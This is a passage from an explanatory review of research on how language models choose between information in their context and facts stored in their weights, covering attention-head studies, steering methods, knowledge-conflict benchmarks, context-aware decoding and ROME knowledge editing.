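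When they also gave GPT-2 XL prompts with both a true and a false statement, it chose the true capital 97.6% of the time. But by blocking attention to different parts of the prompt, they found that the model was copying the true capital from the context and no longer extracting it from the country's name. So an answer that matches the model's stored knowledge can still be copied from the context. Stored knowledge may have influenced which statement the model copied, but the true statement came first in the prompt template, so its position could also have helped.

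To control whether a model answers from memory or from context, Jin and colleagues developed PH3. It first runs the model with an unknown token in place of the false city. Then, for each head, it substitutes the head's output from that run into the original run and measures how the gap between the two answers changes. All other heads keep their original outputs, which isolates the head's own effect. PH3 then switches off the heads that work against the desired source. Averaged over eight models, this raised the use of memory on capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%, and the use of context from 50.3% to 88.8%.

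The heads found using questions about capitals also affected other questions, though less strongly. In GPT-2 XL, switching off context heads raised the share of memorized answers from 59.2% to 97.9% on capitals, but only from 37.2% to 50.9% on a dataset about countries. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) also found different circuits for answering from context and from memory. In the context circuit, the attention of a few heads indicates which passage supplied the answer.

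### Heads that change roles

These experiments mostly used a single false sentence. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) compared three kinds of prompt: a plain question, a question after one false sentence, and a question after a coherent paragraph supporting the false answer. They worked mainly with the small model Gemma-2B and switched off parts of it one at a time.

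Switching off almost any layer's attention or MLP module made the memorized answer less likely on plain questions but more likely after a false paragraph. Only six of the 26 attention modules and one MLP module favoured the memorized answer on all three kinds of prompt.

The effect of individual heads also depended on the prompt. Li and colleagues took the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context answer after one false sentence. After a false paragraph, the effect reversed for two of them. Removing head 3 in layer 9, for example, raised the probability of the context answer by 0.13 after the sentence but lowered it by 0.17 after the paragraph. Li and colleagues conclude that influential heads carry information from both the context and the model's memory, and that the input determines which dominates.

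Fouilhé and colleagues, who repeated Yu and colleagues' behavioural tests on 31 models, take this as evidence that the earlier finding about single heads does not generalize well. The knockout result alone doesn't prove that one head holds both answers, because removing a head also changes what later heads do. A toy model in the same paper shows how such a head could arise. It has two layers with one head each, and Li and colleagues show that ordinary training can produce a second-layer head that both copies and recalls. When the two tasks meet in one prompt, the head gives the memorized answer if

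exp(a₁)·b₁ < exp(a₂)·b₂

and the context answer otherwise. Here a₁ is the attention score for the token to copy, and b₁ is how strongly the head promotes a token it copies. The scores for the subject and its stored answer are a₂ and b₂. The exponentials come from the softmax that turns attention scores into weights, so a small change in where the head attends can reverse the outcome.

### Running the model twice

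If heads depend on each other, removing more of them can help less. After a false paragraph, Gemma-2B gave the memorized answer a probability of 0.03. Removing the single head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24. Removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14, even though removing each of the ten by itself helped.

Li and colleagues designed JUICE ("Just Run Twice") to avoid this. It first scores every head on four example questions, each in several conflict versions. It keeps only the heads whose effect never points the wrong way and selects a small number of the best, typically five. Some of these need strengthening and others weakening. The model then answers each new question in two runs:

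1. In the first run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the program saves the output h₁ of each selected head.
2. In the second run, the program replaces each selected head's current output h₂ with h₂ + β·h₁, where β is positive for heads to strengthen and negative for heads to weaken.

The toy model shows why the saved outputs help. Its first head marks the token that followed the earlier match, and its second head uses the mark to copy that token. Removing both heads stops the copying, but it also removes the second head's ability to recall. JUICE with β = −1 cancels the first head's output instead. Without the mark, the second head recalls Warsaw. JUICE then subtracts the second head's saved output from the first run, which was mostly London, leaving Warsaw.

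The results below are average percentages of correct memorized answers over six kinds of fact.

| Method | Gemma-2B, no conflict | Gemma-2B, false sentence | Gemma-2B, false paragraph | Llama-2-7B, no conflict | Llama-2-7B, false sentence | Llama-2-7B, false paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 | 82.5 | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| Instruction to use memory | 78.1 | 29.6 | 10.5 | 82.5 | 55.0 | 19.8 |
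| PH3 | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 | 80.6 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| JUICE with a single run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 | 80.2 | 74.4 | 71.1 |
| JUICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 | 82.2 | 82.5 | 83.0 |

When the context contained false paragraphs, the unmodified models almost never gave the true answer, but JUICE raised accuracy almost to the level seen without conflicting context. The stored facts were still accessible, and the context had only outweighed them. PH3 did nearly as well as JUICE on false sentences in Llama-2-7B, so JUICE's second run mattered most when the context was persuasive.

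JUICE can also be used to favour the context. On five datasets where the context was right by definition, it raised average accuracy from 45.0% to 66.2% in Gemma-2B and from 34.9% to 66.6% in Llama-2-7B. Whether it is used to favour context or recall, someone has to decide beforehand which source to trust, and the model has to run twice for each answer.

### Steering towards copying or recall

A steering vector can also change the balance between copying and recall, without selecting heads. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) built one from 7,642 examples covering 27 relations. Each example pairs a fact, such as that Elkhorn Ridge is in Antarctica, with two short contexts that both mention a wrong answer, such as the Americas. The relevant context states that Elkhorn Ridge is in the Americas, while the irrelevant one mentions the Americas as a source of heirloom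 seeds.

The researchers recorded the model's internal vectors on both kinds of context and averaged each group. Their "arbitration vector" for a given layer and token position is the difference between the averages:

v = mean(h for irrelevant contexts) − mean(h for relevant contexts)

To steer the model, they add a multiple of it to the vector h at the same layer and kind of position:

h′ = h + α·v

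A positive α moves h towards what the model computes when the context is irrelevant, which should encourage recall, while a negative α should encourage copying.

Farahani and colleagues tested Gemma2-2B, T5Gemma-2B and OLMo-2-1B, which have 1 or 2 billion parameters. To test whether steering could restore recall, they gave the models a false statement that directly answered the question. To test whether it could induce copying, they used a vague sentence that only mentioned the wrong answer, which the models normally ignored. The table shows the best rate across layers for steering at the "object token", the wrong answer in the context. PopQA and EntityQuestions are collections of factual questions. Where the paper's text and a figure caption disagree on a rate, the table gives both.

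| Model | Recall restored, α = 30, PopQA | Recall restored, α = 30, EntityQuestions | Copying induced, α = −3, PopQA | Copying induced, α = −3, EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 66% | 42% or 53% | 34% | 38% |
| T5Gemma-2B | 73% or 74% | 74% | 46% or 54% | 39% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 25% | 36% | 15% | 17% |

Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall, by which they mean that it takes weaker steering, although success rates were higher for recall. Steering toward copying needed a strength of only 3, barely affected the fluency of the output, and worked at the object token, the subject or the last token. Steering toward recall needed a strength of 30, made the output less fluent, and worked only at the object token. At the other two positions, it reduced copying but didn't bring back the true answer.

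In Gemma2-2B, steering at the object token reduced the attention that later layers gave to the false answer and increased their attention to the subject, which may explain why the object token matters. The model then ranked the true answer above the false one at the last position. As in GPT-2 small, recall won largely because the copied answer became weaker.

The tenfold difference in strength is only a rough measure. The researchers tried strengths of 1, 3, 30 and 100, so the minimum for recall could lie well below 30. They also steered towards recall in early layers and towards copying in middle or late ones. Each layer has its own vector, and equal values of α are hard to compare when the vectors differ in length. The success rates aren't directly comparable either, because repeating a name from a vague sentence is a different task from rejecting a clear false claim.

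The prompt also favoured copying, with instructions to copy an answer from the context if there was one and to use the model's own knowledge only if there wasn't. Steering towards recall therefore had to overcome an explicit instruction, which could explain part of the extra force.

Other experiments give mixed support for the asymmetry. Yu and colleagues also found it much easier to increase copying than recall. Jeripity Venkata tested models without steering and found that they followed instructions to use a document more reliably than instructions to use memory. But PH3 raised the use of memory by 44.0 percentage points and the use of context by 38.5, so the asymmetry does not hold for every method.

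The results are also limited because all three models were small. OLMo-2-1B responded much less than the two larger models, and Farahani and colleagues suggest that the size of the asymmetry may depend on scale. But OLMo also comes from a different family, so its weaker response could be due to its size, its training or both. Small models store fewer facts, and larger ones may have more ways to recover a fact when the context contradicts it. The tests also used short, templated contexts, and they don't show how strong the steering would need to be in a frontier model, or whether the object token would still be the only place to restore recall. Every test used a single question, and researchers have seen other steering vectors reverse their effect during a conversation.

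### A single knob for context sensitivity

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for the point where a model selects between the context and its memorized knowledge. They trained Llama-3.1-8B Instruct on prompts that contain a false statement, a question, and an instruction either to ignore the context or to use only the context. The model learned to follow both instructions. They counted a pair of prompts as correct only if the model gave the memorized answer when told to ignore the context and the context answer when told to use it.

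They then took pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction and copied attention outputs from one run into the other. Copying the outputs of layers 12 to 16 at the last position was enough to switch the answer. The context answer became likely only after layer 24, so the earlier layers seem to encode which source to use, and later layers supply the answer.

The researchers searched the residual stream after layer 16 for a single direction u that carries this choice. They froze the model's weights and adjusted u until swapping only the component along u between two runs also swapped the answers. With u scaled to length 1, they can set the choice by hand:

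h′ = h − (u·h)u + c·u

The middle term removes h's component along u, and the last term replaces it with a chosen value c. Setting c = 6 steered the model toward the context, and c = −6 steered it toward memory. With steering and no instruction in the prompt, the model gave both correct answers for 83% of pairs, compared with 95% with the instruction and no steering.

The direction also worked in the original Instruct model, which had not had this training. There it reached 73%, well above the model's score with the instruction alone. In the base model, it worked when the prompt included ten solved examples but failed completely without them. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

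The claim that recall can only be restored at the object token may not hold in general. Minder and colleagues changed only the last position, and their models still returned to the memorized answer. They used larger models and optimized their direction to switch answers, while the arbitration vector is a simple difference of averages. The limit may therefore come from that vector or from the small models it was tested on.

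The knob is a single direction in the residual stream that controls whether the model answers from context or memory. It could work without separate heads for each source, because later heads read the residual stream, and Li and colleagues found that a head's role depends on what it reads. Turning the knob could change where a head with both roles attends, and therefore which answer it supplies.

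Layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B offers some support for this. Minder and colleagues could not transfer either the memorized answer or the context answer between runs without including that layer, and they suggest that it loads one or the other depending on the instruction. However, some heads in layer 24 could handle memory and others the context, which would fit Jin and colleagues' account just as well. Recording each head in that layer while turning the knob would help separate the two accounts. If individual heads have both roles, the same head should promote London at one setting and Warsaw at the other.

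The knob is also the closest known counterpart to the gate in Chan and colleagues' formula. However, Minder and colleagues found their direction using prompts that stated which source to use, so their result shows how a model can act on a choice of source, but not how it chooses when the prompt doesn't specify one.

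## What decides whether memory or context wins

Most prompts don't tell a model whether to answer from memory or from the context. To find out what determines which one it uses, researchers vary the document, the question or the model and count how often each answer appears. One early study found that models often ignored a document that disagreed with their training. Another seemed to contradict it, finding that models almost always followed the document.

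### An apparent contradiction

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another name. One altered passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. Asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany. The researchers measured the balance between the two sources with the memorization ratio:

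M = p(original) ÷ (p(original) + p(substitute))

p(original) is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer, and p(substitute) is the share on which it gives the substitute. The ratio ignores all other answers. A model that gives the original answer 20% of the time, the substitute 50% and something else 30% has a ratio of 20/(20 + 50), or 29%.

To sum up the contradiction, Jeripity Venkata says that models kept to memory 47% of the time in Longpre's experiments but followed the context 96% of the time in the later study. Longpre and colleagues give no such average in their text. They report that the model returned the original answer up to 20% of the time when trained on Natural Questions, a collection of search queries, and up to 75% of the time when trained on questions about news articles.

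Much of the "memory" in these experiments came from fine-tuning on the same kind of question. For the model trained on Natural Questions, the ratio was 29.5% on its own training questions, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. Longpre and colleagues kept every question that the model answered correctly when given the original passage, which it could do without having memorized the answer. The 1.5% ratio may therefore mean that the model had no stored answer to use. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) makes the same point about very low ratios.

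The reliance on memory found in 2021 was also partly a result of how the models were fine-tuned. When Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned them on less relevant passages, the models relied more on memory. Adding passages with swapped names to the training data cut the ratio on training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reported ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on a trivia collection for a model trained with several passages per question.

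The other side of the contradiction comes from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*. They tested eight general-purpose models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, and built a separate set of conflicts for each:

1. The model answers a question with no document and writes a paragraph in support of its answer.
2. ChatGPT writes a new paragraph in support of a different answer.
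3. A classifier checks that each paragraph really supports its answer.
4. The model sees its own paragraph and answers again. If its answer changes, the researchers discard the question, because the stored answer wasn't firm.

The model then chooses between the two answers and "uncertain". ChatGPT's result on the factual questions in PopQA is the closest to the 96% figure. When shown two paragraphs against its stored answer and none in favour, it had a memorization ratio of 3.7%. The other seven models' ratios ranged from 1.7% to 15.8%. The models varied much more on yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, where Vicuna-7B kept to its stored answer 44.9% of the time.

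Xie and colleagues also gave the same models paragraphs with swapped names, as Longpre had done, and the models mostly went back to answering from memory. In one example, the paragraph named London as the capital of the United States but still mentioned the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered Washington D.C. This experiment is better evidence than any comparison of 47% with 96%, because the models stayed the same and only the text changed.

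Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to coherence. The two kinds of text also differ in how much evidence they contain, because a swapped name leaves clues to the original answer in the passage, whereas a freshly written paragraph adds details supporting the false one. The amount of evidence has its own effect. When ChatGPT saw a full paragraph for each answer, it chose the answer that contradicted its memory 56.7% of the time. When the researchers cut the paragraph for that answer down to the bare answer, the rate fell to 18.8%. Cutting down the paragraph that agreed with its memory made almost no difference.

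### Several passages at once

A search tool usually returns more than one document, and some may agree with the model's stored answer. Xie and colleagues varied the mix of documents that agreed and disagreed with it. The results on PopQA, averaged over their eight models, were as follows.

| Passages supporting the stored answer | Average memorization ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 5% |
| 1 of 3 | 33% |
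| 1 of 2 | 54% |
| 2 of 4 | 64% |
| 2 of 3 | 81% |
| 2 of 2 | 97% |

The models usually gave the answer that most of the passages supported. They followed a two-to-one majority 81% of the time when it agreed with their memory and 67% when it didn't. By these figures, the bias towards stored knowledge is moderate, though Xie and colleagues describe a strong "confirmation bias". With one passage on each side, ChatGPT followed the one that contradicted its memory slightly more often. Some models relied more on memory, and GPT-4 gave its stored answer half the time even when two of the three passages contradicted it.

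The stored answer now appears in the context too, so a high ratio in this test may come from copying rather than recall. Jin and colleagues found such copying in GPT-2 XL.

The order of the passages could matter more than their content. Llama2-7B gave its stored answer 33.3% of the time when the passage supporting that answer came first and 82.8% when it came last. Order affected ChatGPT less and in the opposite direction, favoring the first passage, and had almost no effect on GPT-4.

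Irrelevant passages also suppressed recall. When the prompt included one passage unrelated to the question, Llama2-7B gave its stored answer 6.3% of the time and an irrelevant answer 92.4% of the time. ChatGPT mostly chose "uncertain", although it had answered the same questions without a document.

### Confidence and plausibility

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how strong the stored answer was and how far the document departed from it. They wrote 1,294 questions on six subjects, including drug doses, Olympic records and news, and altered the answer in each source document by varying amounts. For example, they might make a dose a fifth larger or ten times larger, or change the name Bob Green slightly, to Rob Greene, or absurdly, to Blob Lawnface.

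The further the altered answer was from the model's own, the less often the model adopted it. The model also favored the document less when it was more confident in its own answer. For every 10-percentage-point rise in the probability of its closed-book answer, its preference for the document fell by between 1 and 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Longpre and colleagues had earlier tested extremely implausible substitutions. When they replaced a number or date with a name, the model returned to the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions.

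Neither signal was enough to keep 2024 models from adopting errors in documents. When a model's answer without the document was right and the document was wrong, Claude Opus adopted the error 31% of the time, Llama-3 53%, GPT-4o 61% and GPT-3.5 63%. The abstract's statement that models override correct knowledge "over 60% of the time" is therefore true only of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. When the document was right and the model's original answer was wrong, all six models followed the document 79–90% of the time. Claude Opus accepted corrections as well as GPT-4o did and was much better at rejecting errors, so being good at one doesn't have to make a model worse at the other.

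### Size, fame and wording across 31 models

Fouilhé and colleagues tested how general such findings are by repeating Yu and colleagues' capitals experiment on 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They combined 218 countries with wrong capitals to make 47,299 prompts, and added smaller sets on athletes' sports, book authors, company founders, company headquarters and official languages.

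Larger models gave the memorized answer more often. The rank correlation between size and P(memorized), on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.48 for capitals and about 0.8 for sports, authors, founders and headquarters. Larger models can also recall more facts. With no false statement in the prompt, Pythia's accuracy across the six subjects rose from 13% at 160 million parameters to 53% at 12 billion. This difference in recall explains less of the trend for capitals, which most models with at least 1.4 billion parameters could recall. The trend is also uneven. On capitals, Pythia-2.8B gave the memorized answer about 64% of the time and Pythia-12B only about 44%.

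Yu and colleagues reported that memory wins more often for countries that appear often in the training text. Fouilhé and colleagues estimated this frequency from word counts in general text and found the same pattern in 17 of the 31 models. In Pythia-12B, memorized answers rose from 11% for the rarest tenth of countries to 75% for the most common tenth. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B did not show the effect. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that these models may have trained on enough text to learn even rare countries well, or that general word frequency may be a poor guide to their training data. An effect would also be hard to detect in Qwen3-14B, because it gave the memorized answer less than 3% of the time for every group of countries. But its base version gave the memorized answer 20–32% of the time and showed no upward trend either.

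Post-training changed the balance between memory and context by large amounts in both directions. On capitals, it raised the share of memorized answers by 41.4 percentage points in Ministral-3 Instruct, and lowered it by 13.8 points in Ministral-3 Reasoning and 10 in Qwen3. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model the same raw text, without the markers that separate turns in a chat, and classified the first ten tokens of its output. This treats the models equally, but it tests chat models outside the format they were trained on and leaves reasoning models no room to reason before their answers are classified.

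**Text around the false statement.** A fluent passage supporting the false claim made the context answer more common in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points. Stating the false capital twice instead of once raised the share of context answers to 85–97% in every Pythia model. Unrelated text raised the share in some models and lowered it in others. When Fouilhé and colleagues put 128 tokens about plant cells between the statement and the question, the share rose from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B but fell by 28 points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 in the 3-billion-parameter Ministral base model.

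The position of the filler also mattered. When the plant-cell filler came first and the false statement came directly before the question, Pythia-2.8B's copying rate was only 41%. If copying simply favoured recent text, the rate should have been higher here.

The statement's meaning also had little effect on small models. Pythia-160M preferred London about 96% of the time whether the statement read "is London" or "is not London", whereas adding "not" cut Pythia-12B's rate from 51% to 9%.

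The wording of a question can affect whether a model gives the memorized answer. In the paper's test of all 31 models, the largest difference was 95 percentage points. Qwen3-14B gave the memorized capital 0% of the time after "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" and 95% of the time after "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The abstract's figure of 80 points matches a different test, which used only the Pythia models and changed only the phrasing, keeping the false statement and filler the same.

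One possible reason is that the question-and-answer form resembles a reading test, in which the passage supplies the answer, while "Of course" usually introduces common knowledge. The swing from 0% to 95% means that a single prompt can't establish whether Qwen3-14B generally relies on its context or its memory.

Fouilhé and colleagues' logit-lens test used 500 prompts per condition. In every model family, the gap between the two capitals' scores became clear only in the second half of the network. This fits with the attention heads that copy and recall being in later layers, although the lens can miss a choice made in earlier layers.

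### Committing to an answer first

Jeripity Venkata argues that studies of conflict disagree because they mix three situations, or "regimes", in which different things decide the answer:

- A model sees one document and a question. The quality of the document matters most.
- The model's own answer and a conflicting document are both in play. What matters most is how well the model knows the fact.
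- The prompt states which source to use. The instruction matters most.

In this scheme, Longpre and Xie both studied the first situation and got different results because one used awkward text and the other fluent text. Jeripity Venkata didn't test that explanation, and the new experiments use only short, assertive sentences. The experiments cover 450 PopQA questions, split into thirds by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. The table gives the share of answers that followed the false statement.

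| Model | Statement alone, all subjects | After own answer, least-viewed third | After own answer, most-viewed third | Told to use own knowledge, least-viewed third | Told to use own knowledge, most-viewed third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% | 3.0% |
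| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 76.5% | 39.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 55.9% | 27.3% |

Across all subjects, GPT-5.5 followed the statement 98.4% of the time, but only 84.0% when it gave its own answer first. Claude's rate fell by about as much, to 85.1%. In both models, most of the fall came from the better-known subjects. Gemini's rate hardly changed, although it followed the statement only 11.8% of the time overall when the prompt told it to use its own knowledge.

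The largest effect in the study came from telling models whether to use the document or their own knowledge. Jeripity Venkata tested this on 100 of the questions. The instruction to use their own knowledge also included a warning that the document might contain errors, which may account for part of the effect.

The fame effect is harder to interpret than it looks in the table, because page views may partly measure whether a model knows a fact at all. Without a document, the models answered only 40% (DeepSeek V3) to 62% (GPT-5.5) of the questions correctly, so many of the "conflicts" were between a false statement and a wrong guess. The subjects are also obscure by everyday standards, since even the top third starts at 2,893 page views a month. In a related test, Llama followed the false statement 83.0% of the time when its closed-book answer was wrong and 56.6% when it was right. The other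 four models showed no significant difference.

The user's wording, as well as the model's own earlier answer, may explain why models follow the false statement less often after committing to an answer. In the conversation, the user introduces the false statement with "New source disagrees", which a model could take as a cue to compare sources. In a version that put the earlier answer into a single message ("You said...") and left out this phrase, Claude followed the false statement 94.2% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.2%. Testing both designs with and without the phrase would separate the effects.

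Jeripity Venkata worked alone, and a program scored the replies by searching for the two answers. The program ignored words of fewer than six letters, so it could miss a reply of just "Nolan". It also couldn't tell which answer the model endorsed when a reply mentioned both. Some of the false answers were impossible, such as a director for *Breaking Bad* who had died decades before the series began. The paper's discussion gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts, but its table lists that figure for obscure ones. These problems are unlikely to erase differences as large as those between the two instructions, but smaller gaps between models deserve more caution.

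### What the task requires

Whether a model should follow a document depends on the task. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) kept the facts the same and varied whether a model had to copy a sentence from a passage, answer from the passage alone, answer from its own knowledge, or report both views. For each model, they found questions on which it consistently held one position, and paired each question with a passage that agreed with that position, plausibly disagreed, or absurdly disagreed. For the origin of the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible alternative to the model's view is the pull of Mars's gravity, and an absurd one is an alien dance party.

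Conflict between the passage and a model's own knowledge hardly affected copying, but it lowered accuracy on all the tasks that required knowledge. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible conflicting one and 71.8% with an absurd one. When it had to answer from the passage alone, absurd passages lowered its accuracy by about 31 points. So in both cases it relied on the source it should have ignored.

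The 33.7% comes from questions with more than one acceptable answer, and the plausible passages gave real, verified alternatives. GPT-5.2 failed to follow the instruction, but many of its answers marked wrong were probably defensible. The results also differ from Jeripity Venkata's finding that models told to use only the document almost always did. That test used one plain sentence about a director or an author, which is much easier to accept than a claim about a dance party on Phobos.

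Sun and colleagues tried to strengthen a plausible conflicting passage either by adding an explanation of why it was right or by repeating it until it was as long as the explained version. Repetition helped at least as much as explanation when the model had to rely on the passage, and it did less damage when the model had to rely on memory. But when the model should have reported both views, repetition raised the share of errors in which it gave only the passage's answer from 32.0% to 45.7%.

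Developers also use language models to grade other models, and a grader has to follow the reference answer it is given, even when its own answer would differ. On 50 answers, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement between the humans was 0.90. In one case, a passage recommended treating toothache at home with motor oil and sandpaper. The question was whether home treatment was possible, and the reference answer was yes. A model's reply repeated the passage's advice and so matched the reference answer, but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous.

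### Facts that change

When a document contradicts a stored fact, one useful clue is whether the fact could have changed. A model that used this clue would accept a report that the baseball player Juan Soto has joined the New York Mets, since athletes change teams, but would reject a report that he was born in Havana, since a birthplace is fixed.

Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026) tested this in *When Facts Change* with 2,380 facts that changed during 2025 and a similar number of stable ones, all from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. They used Qwen3-14B to write one true and one false paragraph about each fact. In their standard prompt, they asked the models to evaluate the paragraph critically before deciding whether to use it. The table shows how often each reasoning model gave the paragraph's answer in the two situations where the clue should help.

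| Model | False paragraph, stable fact | True paragraph, updated fact |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 94.0% | 83.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 91.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.2% | 80.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 76.4% | 68.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 51.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 57.8% | 63.7% |

Only GPT-OSS-120B accepted genuine updates more often than false claims about stable facts, and only by six points. The two GPT-OSS models accepted fewer false claims than the others, but also fewer genuine updates. They seem to be less likely to accept new claims in general, rather than better at telling updates from false claims. As in the PopQA experiments, the models often had no correct answer in memory to begin with. Even GPT-OSS-120B could recall only 57.0% of the stable facts without a document.

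The models' thinking suggests where the process fails. Wallat and colleagues had another model check 1,000 of these texts in each situation for three steps: noticing the conflict, recognizing whether the fact can change, and using that to decide. When the fact was stable and the paragraph false, GPT-OSS-120B noticed the conflict in 42.3% of cases and recognized whether the fact could change in 79.0%, but used that to decide in only 3.5%. On updated facts, it did so in 62.9%. Qwen3-8B usually failed earlier, noticing the conflict in only 16.8% of the stable cases.

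Telling the models to consider whether the answer might change made them write about that possibility more. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on updated facts rose from 51.5% to 71.6%, but none of the six models became noticeably better at rejecting the false paragraph for stable facts. Wallat and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning often has little influence on the answer. That is plausible, but a model may also use the clue without writing it down.

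### When following the context is right

Whether a high rate of following the context is good depends on the situation. A model should follow the context when it is told to in the prompt, when the document contains information newer than the training data, such as a change to a programming library, and when the conversation concerns a fictional world. It should be more careful when a document of unknown origin contradicts a well-established fact. Sometimes it should give both versions and say that they disagree. Models were not especially good at this. Given one passage for each view, GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 when the conflict was plausible and 66.6 when one side was absurd.

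If the prompt doesn't say whether to rely on memory or the document, the sensible choice is whichever is more likely to be right. Suppose a model's recall is correct 80% of the time for some type of question, and a company's own product manual is correct 98% of the time. When the two disagree, the manual is much more likely to be right. If the document is instead an anonymous web page that is correct 60% of the time, the model's recall is more likely to be right. A test that contains only false documents can't measure this judgement, because a model could get a perfect score by ignoring every document. ClashEval therefore includes cases where the document is wrong and cases where the model's recall is wrong.

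In much ordinary use, memory and context don't conflict, and an answer draws on both. In *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) gave nine models up to 50 short facts from a Wikipedia article and asked them to describe the subject. With the longer lists, about 70% of the statements in the answers came from the supplied facts. The rest were additions, such as the passenger capacity of the Boeing 717 in an answer based on facts about its engines and seats. The paper counts every addition as stored knowledge, although some were errors. A user who wants a faithful summary may not want even the correct additions.

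### Context-aware decoding

Developers who want the context to win can also change how a program turns the model's scores into an answer. Context-aware decoding, a method by Weijia Shi and colleagues, runs the model twice for each token, once with the document in the prompt and once without it. It then combines the two logits of every possible token:

adjusted logit = (1 + a) × logit with context − a × logit without context

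The number a sets the method's strength, and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Suppose a document states that London is the capital of Poland, and a = 0.5. The logits below are invented, and the probabilities are calculated over only two answers, London and Warsaw.

| | Warsaw | London | Probability of London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the document | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.02 |
| With the document | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.38 |
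| Adjusted | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 4.0 = 1.0 | 1.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.0 = 2.25 | 0.78 |

The formula is easier to understand in another form:

adjusted logit = logit with context + a × (logit with context − logit without context)

The term in brackets is the change in scores caused by the document. The document lowered Warsaw's score by 2.0 and raised London's by 1.5, and the method adds half of each change again. In this example, London overtakes Warsaw once a exceeds about 0.14. If a document leaves the scores unchanged, the method has no effect at any value of a.

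The method needs no training and no search for particular attention heads, but it roughly doubles the computation and requires access to the logits. It also amplifies a document's influence whether the document is right or wrong. In the example, it makes a model that would probably have answered correctly likely to answer incorrectly. Wallat and colleagues object to such methods in general because they are built on the assumption that retrieved text is more reliable than memory.

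Wu and colleagues tried to choose between memory and context case by case. Their program generates one answer with the document and one without, then keeps the answer whose tokens have the higher average probability. This improved accuracy in all three models they tested, although the models also kept more of their own wrong answers. But the two probabilities are not on the same scale, and a model can give a very high probability to a falsehood it has just read. Xie and colleagues sampled cases in which Llama2-7B had followed a false paragraph, and in 91.3% of them the model had given the false answer a probability of at least 95%.

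## What knowledge editing shows about stored facts

Knowledge editing gives a model a new claim by changing its weights rather than its prompt. If the model's answers then change across many wordings and tasks, they depended on information in the weights. The new claim is usually false, since the model might have given a true answer without the edit.

### ROME and the rank-one update

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME changes one matrix in one of the middle MLP layers that causal tracing had highlighted.

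The key-value account of MLP layers gave each hidden unit its own key and value. Meng and colleagues instead treat the activations of all the hidden units together as a single key, k, and the layer's whole output as the value. The layer's second matrix, W, then works as a memory that returns Wk when it receives k. To store the false fact that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME takes three steps:

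1. It computes the key k*. The program runs 50 short texts that end in "Space Needle" through the model and averages the activations at the last token of the name. The texts begin with different random words, so the key depends little on what comes before the name.
2. It computes the value v*. An optimizer searches for an output vector at that position that makes the model predict "Paris" when asked for the city. It also penalizes vectors that change how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains a tower.
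3. It changes W so that k* retrieves v*.

For the third step, let the columns of K be the keys already in the memory and the columns of V their values. ROME looks for the matrix Ŵ that keeps ŴK as close as possible to V, in squared error, while making Ŵk* exactly equal to v*. The solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Λ = (v* − Wk*) ÷ ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

where C = KKᵀ and ᵀ turns a column into a row. If W was already the best fit to the old keys and values, then WC = VKᵀ. With the new condition, the best fit satisfies ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ, where Λ is a column of Lagrange multipliers that enforce the condition. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (Ŵ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ, and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives the update. Putting this into Ŵk* = v* then fixes Λ.

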